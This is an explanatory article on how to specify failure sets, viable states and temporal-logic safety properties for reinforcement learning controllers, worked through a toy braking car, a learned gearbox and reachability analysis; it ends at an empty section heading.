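# Specifying safe states and failure conditions for reinforcement learning agents

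## What a safe state is for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Researchers have applied it to robot control, autonomous driving, game playing and medical treatment planning. The program takes an action, the world changes in response, and the program receives a number that scores the result. It adjusts its choices to collect a higher total over time. This procedure doesn't rule out disasters. A controller with an excellent average score can still occasionally run a car into a wall, so anyone who wants to put it in a real car needs a separate argument that it won't.

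Formal verification aims to supply that argument by mathematical proof. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) observed in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that every such effort starts with an exact statement of the property to prove, and that getting this statement right is often the hardest part for large industrial systems. For an agent that must not fail, the statement has to specify which states count as failures and which states the agent can reach.

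### States, actions and policies

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, assigns everything outside the agent to the environment, which for a learned driving controller includes the car's own brakes. A state is the values, at one moment, of all the variables that determine what can happen next. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

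The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) lists its parts as the time steps, the states, the actions, a table of probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A car's position alone is therefore not a state in this sense, and it is not enough to judge safety, because a car ten metres from a wall can stop in time at walking pace but not at motorway speed.

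A small braking problem is enough to show most of the difficulties. A car has d free cells between it and a wall, and a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller changes v by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the car then moves v cells, so that d falls by v. The state is the pair (d, v), and failure is any state with d below 0. Suppose the car starts at rest with eight free cells, in state (8, 0), and compare two policies:

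- The hurried policy accelerates whenever more than two cells are free and brakes otherwise. The car goes through (8, 0), (7, 1), (5, 2), (2, 3) and (0, 2), and crashes at (−1, 1).
- The cautious policy never exceeds speed 1 and brakes when no cells are left. The car rolls up to the wall and stops at (0, 0).

### Why a low reward for crashing is not a failure condition

If the reward function only subtracts a penalty for crashing, enough progress can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the car gets one point for each cell it moves, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for a crash. The hurried run, which ends in a crash, scores about 6.69, while the best possible run without a crash scores about 6.53, so an agent that optimises this reward perfectly will crash. With a penalty of 5, the hurried run scores about 4.06, which is less than the best run without a crash, but enough additional progress could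 outweigh that penalty too.

Published reward functions have had this fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed research papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found nine whose reward functions they could evaluate on two simple trajectories: a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total reward. They then calculated how rarely a car would have to crash before each reward function rated driving above staying parked. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the survey is some years old, so the numbers don't measure current practice. They do show that competent people can include a crash penalty and still get a reward function that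 favours crashing.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that with a large enough finite penalty for failure, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it is avoidable, and that larger penalties do no harm to optimality. The proof assumes that failure occurs at most T steps after it becomes unavoidable. The formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γ^T, because the agent discounts later failures. At γ = 0.9, that factor is about 1.2 for a two-step delay and about 194 for a fifty-step one. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and the theorem covers only optimal policies, which training may not find.

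The result also does not hold under entropy regularisation, a common training method that rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action random. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that no finite penalty exactly reproduces the constraint in this setting, although a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes.

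A failure condition is a yes-or-no test on a state or sequence of states, and no amount of reward changes the result.

### The target: no reachable failure

Call the set of all states that meet a failure condition the failure set, F. To get the reachable set, R, begin with the allowed starting states, add every state that the policy and environment can produce from them in one step, and repeat until nothing new appears. The verification target is then short:

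R ∩ F = ∅

In words, R and F have no state in common. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) expresses the same condition, which does not involve rewards, in terms of trajectories. No trajectory that starts in the initial set is in an unsafe state at any time t.

For the cautious policy, R has ten members: (8, 0), the eight states from (7, 1) down to (0, 1), and (0, 0). None has d below 0, so the policy meets the target. The hurried policy has only six reachable states, but it fails the target because one of them is (−1, 1). We can list the states by hand here because there are so few. Real controllers have continuous states and large networks, so checking them requires the approximate methods described later.

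The target is what computer scientists call a safety property, a term from Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on concurrent programs. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by defining both in terms of the finite beginnings of runs. If a run violates a safety property, the violation has occurred by some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, because the good thing may happen later.

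"d never falls below 0" is a safety property, because one recorded crash refutes it. "The car eventually reaches the wall and stops" is a liveness property. No finite recording can refute it, however long the car has been sitting still. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property: "The car stops at the wall within 20 steps" is refuted if 20 steps pass without a stop there.

A car that never moves satisfies the safety property. Knox and colleagues discuss a practical version of this problem, in which a heavy collision penalty leaves a half-trained agent stuck in the habit of not driving. Designers therefore usually want liveness as well as safety, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Both involve reachability, since failure must be unreachable and the goal must be reachable. No run may reach failure, but it is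 seldom enough that some run reaches the goal, because a passenger wants the current run to arrive.

### Three meanings of "safe"

In the basic definition, a safe state is one that the agent can reach and that meets none of the agent's failure conditions. Researchers and engineers also use "safe" in three other ways, and the braking problem shows how they differ.

| State (d, v) | Not a failure | Hurried policy never fails from it | Some policy could avoid failure from it |
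|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (5, 2) | yes | no | yes |
| (2, 3) | yes | no | no |
| (−1, 1) | no | no | no |

In row (2, 3), the car has not hit anything and has two free cells in front of it, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Braking as hard as possible takes it to (0, 2) and then to (−1, 1), and keeping its speed only makes it crash sooner. A state like this is called irrecoverable because it is not yet a failure, but every way of acting leads to one. A monitor that only checks whether d is below 0 would report a problem only after braking could no longer prevent the crash.

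State (5, 2), by contrast, is viable, meaning that at least one way of acting avoids failure forever. Two braking steps bring the car to rest at (4, 0). The hurried policy still crashes from (5, 2), so a state's viability is no evidence of what a particular network will do there. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, distinguishes the viability of a state from the safety of a controller. It calls the set of viable states the "viability kernel" and calls a controller "safe for" a point if the controller's trajectory from that point never enters the failure set.

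Almost any physical system has irrecoverable states, and a designer does not have to remove them. Under the cautious policy the car never exceeds speed 1, so it cannot reach (2, 3) from a standing start, and that state does no harm. If R and F share no state over an unlimited time, no reachable state is irrecoverable, because any state that follows from a reachable state is also reachable.

Even careful definitions differ in small ways that affect which states count as viable. In the 2021 paper, failure is final. In the 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues let a run continue after a failure and count failures only from the next step, so a state can be both a failure and viable. That makes sense for a robot that can fall over and get up again, but less sense for a car that has crashed into a wall.

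### An early statement for reinforcement learning

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, drew most of these distinctions for agents that learn on industrial plant. They began from a fatal transition, a single step whose reward falls below a set threshold. This does turn reward into a failure condition, but only by adding a cut-off and applying it to each step separately, so that good steps cannot make up for a bad one. The rest follows from that:

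- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither.

If a crash is the fatal transition, (2, 3) is supercritical, (5, 2) is critical because accelerating leads to (2, 3), and (8, 0) is safe. "Safe" is stricter here than "viable" because it means that no single action can make a crash unavoidable.

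The test case was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine with two variables, fuel and a damaging vibration called humming. More fuel gives more power, but each step multiplies the humming by roughly twice the fuel level. By the simulation's equations, a turbine with fuel 0.9 and humming 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, far above the optimal policy's long-run average of 1.166, but it can no longer avoid failure. Even if the controller cuts fuel by the maximum of 0.05 at every step, humming climbs to about 8.9 by the sixth step and the reward drops to about −1.65, below the fatal threshold of −1.

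To stay out of such states, the team estimated, for each action, the lowest reward still to come if a backup policy took over afterwards. They tried one backup policy written in advance and one learned from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. Exploration stayed safe in both experiments and covered large parts of the state space, though less with the learned backup. Both experiments used a two-variable simulation with no randomness, and the team left high-dimensional states and errors in the safety estimate as open questions.

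Their definition of a safe policy also requires the policy to return from every critical state to a safe one in finitely many steps. The cautious car fails this requirement even though it will never crash. It stops at (0, 0), which is a critical state because one press of the accelerator would cause a crash, and it can't back away because it has no reverse gear. The requirement is reasonable during exploration, when the next action may be random, but for a fixed policy it rules out a car that has parked successfully.

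### What a full specification contains

A checkable safety claim needs more than a set of failure states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the whole problem: given a policy, an environment, starting states, failure states, a number of steps k and a probability limit, check that the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps stays within the limit. For the cautious car, the specification looks like this.

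| Part | Braking problem |
|---|---|
| Failure set | every state with d below 0 |
| Starting states | (8, 0) only |
| Horizon | unlimited |
| Environment assumptions | the wall stays put; speed commands take effect exactly; the controller reads d and v without error |
| Strength of claim | no run fails |

Changing any one entry can change whether the same policy passes. If the hurried policy starts with five free cells instead of eight, it never exceeds speed 2, and it stops at (1, 0) and stays there. If it starts with eight but the horizon is four steps, it passes, because the crash comes on the fifth step. The car is then at (0, 2) when the check ends, which is an irrecoverable state, so passing a finite-horizon check does not guarantee that the agent can avoid failure afterwards.

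Environment assumptions are easy to leave unstated. For a toy automatic gearbox, van Wesel and Goodloe listed theirs, including that slopes are no more than 20%, that sensor readings are accurate to within 5%, and that sensors never fail. They warn that breaking an assumption can invalidate all the analysis built on it. The proof that the cautious car never crashes holds only if its brakes always work, because a single failed brake command at (0, 1) puts it into the wall.

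A safety claim can be that no run fails or, less strictly, that the probability of failure is at most p. Bacci and Parker's limit on this probability has to hold from each starting state separately, so averaging over many harmless starting states cannot hide a dangerous one.

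## Writing down what counts as failure

In the braking problem, the failure set could be written in one line as every state with d below 0. For a real machine, someone has to work out which states count as failures, and everything proved afterwards depends on the answer. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) requires that no failure be reachable even under the worst behaviour the environment allows, but it takes the set of unsafe states as given. Its definition doesn't test whether that set is right, so a proof can succeed even if the designer has left out a harm.

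### From a harm to a signed function

A designer can get from a worry to a failure condition in five steps:

1. List the harms that the agent could cause.
2. For each harm, find the state variables that reveal it.
3. Choose the threshold where the harm begins, and add a margin for sensor error and delay.
4. Write the condition as a function h(s) that is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else.
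5. Check that the system can measure every variable in h while it runs.

For the braking car, the harm is hitting the wall, the variable is d, the threshold is 0, and h(s) = d. Suppose the distance sensor can read one cell too high. A reading of 0 might mean that the car is already in the wall, so the designer writes h(s) = d − 1, where d is the reading. The cautious policy fails this stricter condition because it stops at a reading of 0. It would have to stop one cell earlier, even when the sensor is right.

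The sign of h shows whether the state counts as a failure, and its size shows how far the state is from failure. To combine several harms, the designer takes the smallest of their values, h(s) = min(h₁(s), h₂(s), …), which is negative whenever any one of them is. If the variables have different units, it helps to divide each by a typical size first, which leaves the signs unchanged because the divisor is positive.

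The minimum is the wrong choice when failure takes two things at once. As an example of a clear safety rule, van Wesel and Goodloe write that civil aircraft must keep 1,000 feet apart vertically and 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. Read literally, that "and" makes it a failure for one aircraft to fly directly over another at any height. Air traffic controllers normally need only one of the two separations, so failure means that both are too small, and the formula needs a maximum:

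h = max(vertical feet / 1,000 − 1, horizontal miles / 5 − 1)

For two aircraft 2,000 feet apart, one directly above the other, the maximum gives +1 and the minimum gives −1. Which one is correct depends on whether the English rule uses "and" or "or".

### A learned gearbox

Van Wesel and Goodloe's automatic gearbox is a toy example, but it is closer to a real machine than a car on a grid. At each step the controller shifts up, shifts down or stays in gear. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. The controller gets a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second quickly, a penalty for not getting there within 40 seconds, and another penalty for any action that would break the gearbox. The state consists of the speed in whole metres per second, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute (RPM), and the current gear.

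Besides those about slopes and sensors, the assumptions include that the car only moves forward, the engine and gearbox work as expected, the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 RPM, the learning converges (settles on a stable result), similar inputs have similar outputs, and nobody is interfering with the system. The eight requirements that follow restrict four kinds of thing.

| Requirement | In plain words | What it restricts |
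|---|---|---|
| R1 | No shift down in first gear | Single actions |
| R2 | No shift up in fifth gear | Single actions |
| R3 | Engine never above 6,000 RPM | States |
| R4 | Engine never below 1,000 RPM, except in first gear | States |
| R5 | No two shifts in immediate succession | Sequences |
| R6 | No shifting "too quickly" | Sequences |
| R7 | The learning converges | The learning algorithm |
| R8 | The rate of convergence has a bound | The learning algorithm |

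R1 and R2 are easy to check once learning has stopped. An engineer looks up every table entry for first gear and confirms that "shift down" is never the preferred action, then does the same for fifth gear and "shift up".

R3 and R4 fit the five steps directly. For R3, h(s) = 6,000 − RPM. For R4, h(s) = RPM − 1,000 in second gear and above, and any positive constant in first. The fifth step, measurement, is harder. The sensors are accurate to within 5%, so a reading of 5,700 can come from an engine turning at 6,000. The controller also receives readings only in steps of 500. The step from 5,500 to 5,999 contains readings above 5,700, so a designer who wants certainty has to count the whole step as failure. At the bottom of the range, the same reasoning raises the limit from 1,000 to 1,500. The permitted band shrinks from 5,000 RPM to 4,000, mostly because of the coarse steps.

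A car can also obey all eight requirements while breaking an assumption behind them. R4 lets the engine fall below 1,000 RPM in first gear, presumably because a car has to start from rest, but the assumption about what the engine can handle has no such exception.

R7 and R8 are claims about the training method, so no state of the car can violate them. R7 is also close to circular, because it requires convergence and van Wesel and Goodloe also assume convergence. They add the assumption because Q-learning's mathematical proof of convergence may not carry over to practice. Even a guarantee of convergence would not help much with safety, since a learner can converge on a policy that wrecks the engine.

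### What "too quickly" means

R6 can't get past the second step of the procedure because no state variable measures "too quickly". The phrase could refer to gearbox wear, jolts that passengers feel, or a controller that keeps switching back and forth between gears. Van Wesel and Goodloe make it exact by choosing a number η (eta) and making it illegal to shift twice with fewer than η "stay in gear" actions in between. With η = 1 this is the same rule as R5, so any larger value makes R5 redundant.

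A machine can check the exact rule, but the rule no longer quite matches what the English meant. With η = 3, a gearbox that keeps shifting up and down obeys the rule if it waits three steps between shifts, though most drivers would think it was faulty. The rule also forbids some shifts that the car needs. If the driver brakes hard just after a shift up, the engine may drop towards 1,000 RPM, and R4 then requires an immediate shift down that R6 prohibits. The vague version had no such conflict, because nobody would call a necessary shift too quick. Because η is measured in steps, halving the length of a step also halves the waiting time, even if the specification stays the same.

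Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of requiring that an agent "not behave erratically". Making this wording more precise can leave other unwanted behaviour outside every requirement, and learning algorithms are known for finding solutions that people did not consider. One response is to keep the vague requirement next to the formula, so that a reviewer can still question whether behaviour that satisfies the formula is wanted. Another is to infer the failure condition from examples instead of writing it by hand.

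### Failures that depend on history

Even with η settled, R6 doesn't define a failure set over the gearbox's states. Suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second and 3,000 RPM in third gear, but one changed gear a moment ago and the other a minute ago. Shifting now would break R6 only in the first car, yet the two cars are in identical states, because speed, engine speed and gear don't record when the last shift happened.

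Other published rules also can't be checked from a single reading. Landers and Doryab describe one for a simulated racing car: if the last six engine-speed readings hardly differ, the acceleration command must not change by more than 0.49 between the last two steps.

Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about whole sequences of states. It adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if-then".

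| Operator | True when | Gearbox example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G(RPM ≤ 6,000) |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F(speed ≥ 30) |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that | (gear = 1) U (speed ≥ 5) |
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | X(not shift) |

Let "shift" be true at any step where the controller changes gear in either direction. With η = 3, R6 becomes:

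G(shift → X ¬shift ∧ XX ¬shift ∧ XXX ¬shift)

In words, whenever the controller shifts, it does not shift again in the next three steps. The arrow means "if–then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

LTL counts steps and has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to continuous measurements and attaches time limits to them. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on learned driving and ship navigation, uses it partly because every formula also comes with a number, the robustness margin, for how well or badly a run complied. For one minute of driving, R3 in STL is:

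G[0, 60 s] (6,000 − RPM ≥ 0)

An "always" condition is scored at its worst moment, so the margin is the smallest value of 6,000 − RPM during the minute. If the engine peaks at 5,900 RPM, the margin is +100, and if it peaks at 6,150, the margin is −150. An "eventually" condition is scored at its best moment, so if the goal is to reach 30 metres per second within 40 seconds, a car that gets no faster than 27 scores −3.

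The margin extends the signed function h from a single state to a whole run, but it doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. An engine that reaches 6,150 RPM for an instant gets the same −150 as one that stays there for the full minute, though only the second is likely to need replacing. If duration matters to the harm, the designer has to include it in the formula.

### Adding memory to the state

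A sequence rule becomes a failure set again if the state remembers enough of the past. For R6, one extra variable will do: a countdown c of the steps left before the next legal shift. Each shift sets c to η, and each stay lowers it by one until it reaches 0. A shift while c is above 0 sends the system to a special state marked "failed". With η = 3, an early second shift looks like this:

| Step | c before | Action | c after |
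|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Up | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Stay | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Stay | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Down | failed |

The failure set now contains only the marked state. As in the braking problem, the target is that no reachable state is in the failure set. Computer scientists call a memory device like this countdown an automaton, and they call its combination with the original decision process a product. Krasowski describes earlier work by Hasanbeig and colleagues that constructs the automaton from the temporal-logic formula, so the designer does not have to invent the countdown.

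The countdown multiplies the number of states by η + 1, and adding more sequence rules multiplies it further. The policy also has to receive c as an input. Van Wesel and Goodloe's controller receives only speed, engine speed and gear, so after training it picks the same action in a given state whether it last shifted one step ago or twenty. It might satisfy R6 by luck, but it lacks the information to do so reliably. Measuring c is easy, since the controller can count its own commands.

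This method works for any safety property written in LTL, but it can't produce a failure set for a liveness property such as "eventually reach 30 metres per second" unless the designer adds a deadline.

### Avoiding bad states, staying in good ones, and obeying rules

Krasowski sorts the safety specifications in the thesis into three kinds: avoid unsafe states, stay in safe states, and comply with temporal-logic rules. The general form is G(¬Φ), where Φ describes a situation that must never arise. Avoiding unsafe states is the special case where Φ is "the vehicle is in an unsafe state".

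For the braking car, the first kind is G(d ≥ 0). It is short, and anyone can check that it means "don't hit the wall", but it does not classify state (2, 3) as a failure, even though a crash is already certain there.

An example of the second kind is the rule that the car must stay in states with d at least 0 and v at most 1. From each of these states, at least one action leads to another of them, so a controller can obey the rule forever by looking one step ahead. The set excludes (5, 2), from which the car could stop easily, so the car drives more slowly than it needs to. Krasowski's example from real driving is the set of states from which a car can stop safely even if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

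R6 and most traffic rules belong to the third kind, which can express the most. But according to Krasowski, most learning methods with hard guarantees accept only sets of safe or unsafe states. Adding memory is one way around that limit.

A badly chosen set can make an agent useless without making it unsafe. Krasowski notes that even "never collide" must be specified carefully, because a loose version may leave standing still at a junction as the only provably safe action. Something similar happened in Krasowski's own work on city driving, where the learned driver reached its goal significantly less often when the safety check covered crossing intersections. In the thesis, Krasowski attributes this to a cautious specification that ignored right of way, so the car could not count on others to yield.

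Krasowski also wrote the collision-avoidance rules for ships in metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals, and applied the formulas to about 500 encounters from recorded ship traffic. Compliance was high, as one would expect if the formulas match what competent crews do. This is useful evidence that the rules are not too strict, but weaker evidence that they are not too lenient, because ships would also comply with a formula that permits nearly everything.

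### What researchers usually specify

Most specifications in the research literature are much simpler than traffic law. Landers and Doryab's table of common test problems has 24 entries. They label twelve as safety properties, six as robustness properties and three as liveness properties. The other three concern stability, smoothness and limits on action size. Only some of the entries convert directly into a signed function.

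| Test problem | Specification | Signed function |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Pole angle stays within a range | largest permitted angle − size of angle |
| Platoon of cars | No two cars closer than a threshold | smallest gap − threshold |
| Underpowered car in a valley | Car does not go over the left-hand hill | position − position of the left crest |
| Video streaming | After excellent downloads, request higher resolution | none on a single moment; it links an action to a history |
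| Internet congestion control | After good conditions, sending rate eventually rises | none; it has no deadline |

The robustness entries require that a small change in the input not change the chosen action. This is useful, but it is not a failure condition, because a policy that steers into a wall with or without slight noise in the camera image meets the requirement.

The survey also describes a tool for experts who know the machine but don't write logic. They build specifications from four types of constraint: a variable stays within a range, several variables satisfy a linear inequality, one output is the largest, or a variable takes only discrete values. Software then encodes the specification and the network together for an existing solver.

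### Ranking actions instead of bounding outputs

The "largest output" block matters because many learned controllers score each action and take the highest-scoring one. The usual property for a neural network is that if the inputs lie in certain ranges, a given output lies between two limits. These limits are of little use to an engineer when the agent only compares scores, because whether a score of 0.8 for turning left leads to a left turn depends on the score for turning right.

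Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed "behavioural properties", which rank actions. In their example, a robot has distance readings in four directions and can turn left or right. Suppose that measurements show it needs 0.07 metres of clearance to escape an obstacle by turning away, even at top speed. The property is then:

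If the distance on the right is at most 0.07 and the other three distances are greater, the score for "right" is lower than the score for "left".

Each such rule covers many situations, and a trained network seldom obeys it in all of them. Corsi and colleagues therefore report a violation rate, the share of the input region where the network breaks the rule. They tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance task with two rules, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. They picked six networks that all earned the maximum reward. Across these networks, as the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. A network that satisfied all 15 standard properties for this task had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%.

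Two common-sense rules distinguished networks that could not be told apart by their reward, and worked almost as well as fifteen detailed rules. The evidence comes from one task and six hand-picked networks. The collision figures come from comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations, not from simulated flights.

The violation rate is also easy to misread. The 2021 paper calls it an upper bound on the real probability of failure, but it weights every input equally, and an agent doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If the rule fails in 1% of the region and the robot spends half its time in that 1%, the violation rate is far below the real probability of failure. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), by the same three researchers, had warned that the rate does not measure the true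 probability of a violation.

More importantly, a sensible rule about actions may not prevent the harm. In the braking car example, the hurried policy satisfies the rule "never accelerate with two or fewer free cells" in every state, so its violation rate is zero, but the car still hits the wall because by then it is going too fast. Behavioural properties are good for comparing networks, but to claim that the car won't crash, we still need the condition on d.

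### Translating requirements with language models

Most requirements begin as English sentences, and few engineers can write temporal logic. Language models can translate a requirement into a formula in seconds, and two recent studies measured how often the formula matches the requirement.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems and had experts write the correct LTL for each. Given only a plain instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 49 of them right, or 43.8%. It found 98.5% of the basic facts in the sentences, and 89.3% of its formulas were valid notation. Most of its errors were in how it combined those facts. Nearly half of its formulas were therefore valid but incorrect, so a verification tool would accept them and check the wrong condition.

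Their own system, Req2LTL, uses a language model to break each sentence into a tree of conditions and time relations, then applies fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. With the same model, this raised accuracy to 88.4%, and every formula was valid. Engineers corrected the 13 remaining errors within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. The test set left out requirements with explicit times, such as a response within 5 seconds, because LTL can't express them. A real project would have to handle those too.

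One of the 13 errors involves the same problem as R6. Under one requirement, the control system had to start a heading adjustment "as soon as possible" after a command. The model translated this as "eventually", which would permit a delay of any length. The experts' answer, "at the next step", is a better reading, but it isn't in the English either and had to come from someone who knew the spacecraft.

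Newer models do well on many requirements but still get some wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models five times each, producing 450 formulas. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These requirements differ from the spacecraft set, so the gap between 44% and 83% doesn't measure progress. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

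The averages hide large differences between requirements. The models translated two of the 15 correctly every time, but managed only 17% on one that permits a manual override except under two named conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was:

G((automatic mode ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override permitted)

This formula permits the override when neither e nor h holds, but it doesn't prohibit the override when either does. An if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so when e or h holds, the formula is satisfied even if the system permits the override. To prohibit the override, the formula must put e and h in the "if" part: G((e ∨ h) → ¬override permitted), where ∨ means "or".

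The most common faults in the study were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a basic fact badly (29). In another 23 cases, the formula could be true while the system was violating the requirement. These faults are the most dangerous for a safety proof because a formula that is too weak lets a bad policy pass, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. When a formula is too strict, a good policy fails and someone investigates. Newcomb and Ochoa advise engineers to inspect every generated if–then statement by hand.

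## Working out which states can still avoid failure

The braking car's failure condition, "d is below 0", doesn't identify irrecoverable states such as (2, 3). To find these states, a designer needs to know what each action does as well as which states are failures. The designer can then work backwards from the failures, using a calculation that control engineers call backward reachability.

### Removing the doomed states

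Start with every state that isn't a failure and call this set K₀. Remove each state from which every action leads out of the set. Then repeat with the smaller set, until a pass removes nothing. In symbols:

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ)

Pre(K) is the set of states from which at least one action leads into K. For the braking car, K₀ is the set of states with d ≥ 0, and the calculation finishes in three passes.

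| Pass | States removed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | Even full braking puts the car past the wall on the next step |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Full braking leads to (0, 2), which is already gone |
| 3 | none | The calculation stops |

So only four states are irrecoverable, and all the others with d at least 0 are viable.

After k passes, the set contains exactly the states from which the car can avoid failure for at least k more steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proved that these shrinking sets converge to the viability kernel, the set of all viable states. The proof assumes that K₀ includes its boundary, that the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and that the outcome varies continuously with the state and action. If outcomes are random, an action counts only if it leads into K with probability 1.

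Stopping the calculation early is dangerous because each intermediate set contains all the viable states but may also contain states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, after one pass on the braking car, the set still includes (2, 3), even though the car can't avoid failure from there.

### The worst moment of the best run

A set only gives a yes or no. The safety value function V also gives the distance from trouble:

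V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

Here h is the signed function from the failure condition, so h = d for the braking car. V(s) is the smallest margin h that the agent reaches from s when it acts to keep that minimum as high as possible. From (2, 3), full braking gives margins of 2, 0 and −1, so V = −1.

A car that brakes from speed v still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells. Therefore V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2, and a state is viable when d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

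| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The four negative entries are the four states that the backward calculation removed.

V also provides a controller, which picks the action with the highest V at the next state. From (5, 2), braking leads to a value of 4, holding speed to 2, and accelerating to −1. Only accelerating makes a crash unavoidable, so a shield built from V would block it and allow the other two actions.

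The usual reinforcement learning equation, V(s) = max over actions of [reward + γV(next state)], adds up rewards over time, so high rewards at some steps can outweigh a crash, as they did with the small crash penalty. If we scored runs by adding up d at each step, the hurried run, with d equal to 8, 7, 5, 2, 0 and −1, would score 21, while a car parked one cell from the wall for six steps would score 6. If we take the minimum instead, the hurried run scores −1 and the parked car scores 1.

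Many safe reinforcement learning methods limit the expected total cost of violations. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, point out that even the optimal policy under such a limit can violate the safety condition on individual runs. For example, if a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred stays within the limit.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

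Real cars don't move in whole cells. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the same calculation in continuous time, where the state x changes at a rate f(x, u) that depends on the control u. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, write the equation for avoiding failure until a final time T in this form, with h as the margin:

0 = min{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }, with V(x, T) = h(x)

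Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment is now, so V equals the current margin. If the second is zero, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant as the system moves along its best path.

A car that can brake at a rate of at most a has a stopping distance of v²/(2a), so over a long horizon V = d − v²/(2a). While the car brakes fully, d and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so V doesn't change, as the equation requires.

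Avoidance is one of five standard tasks that Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list. The others are:

- being in a target set at a final time
- reaching a target by a final time
- being in a target set at the final time without breaking a constraint on the way
- reaching a target by the final time without breaking a constraint first

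None of the five problems includes all the others, so Hirsch and colleagues defined a more general one. The system has to reach a moving target in time or be in a given set at the end, and in either case obey a constraint until then. For example, a car might have to turn into a side road within ten seconds or be standing still when the ten seconds are up, without touching the wall. The equation stays the same and only the condition at the final time changes. Solving the two halves separately and taking the better answer can be too pessimistic, because if the environment can interfere, a controller may be able to guarantee that one of the two outcomes will happen but not which one.

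The traditional way to solve the equation is to compute V at every point of a grid, which gives accurate answers for small systems. Wang and Zhang used a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points, about 331,000 in all, to check their results on a car with three state variables. But every extra variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per variable, a six-variable system needs 10¹² points, and a 13-variable drone needs 10²⁶. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) give this exponential growth as the main reason engineers could only verify low-dimensional systems this way.

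### Learning the value function

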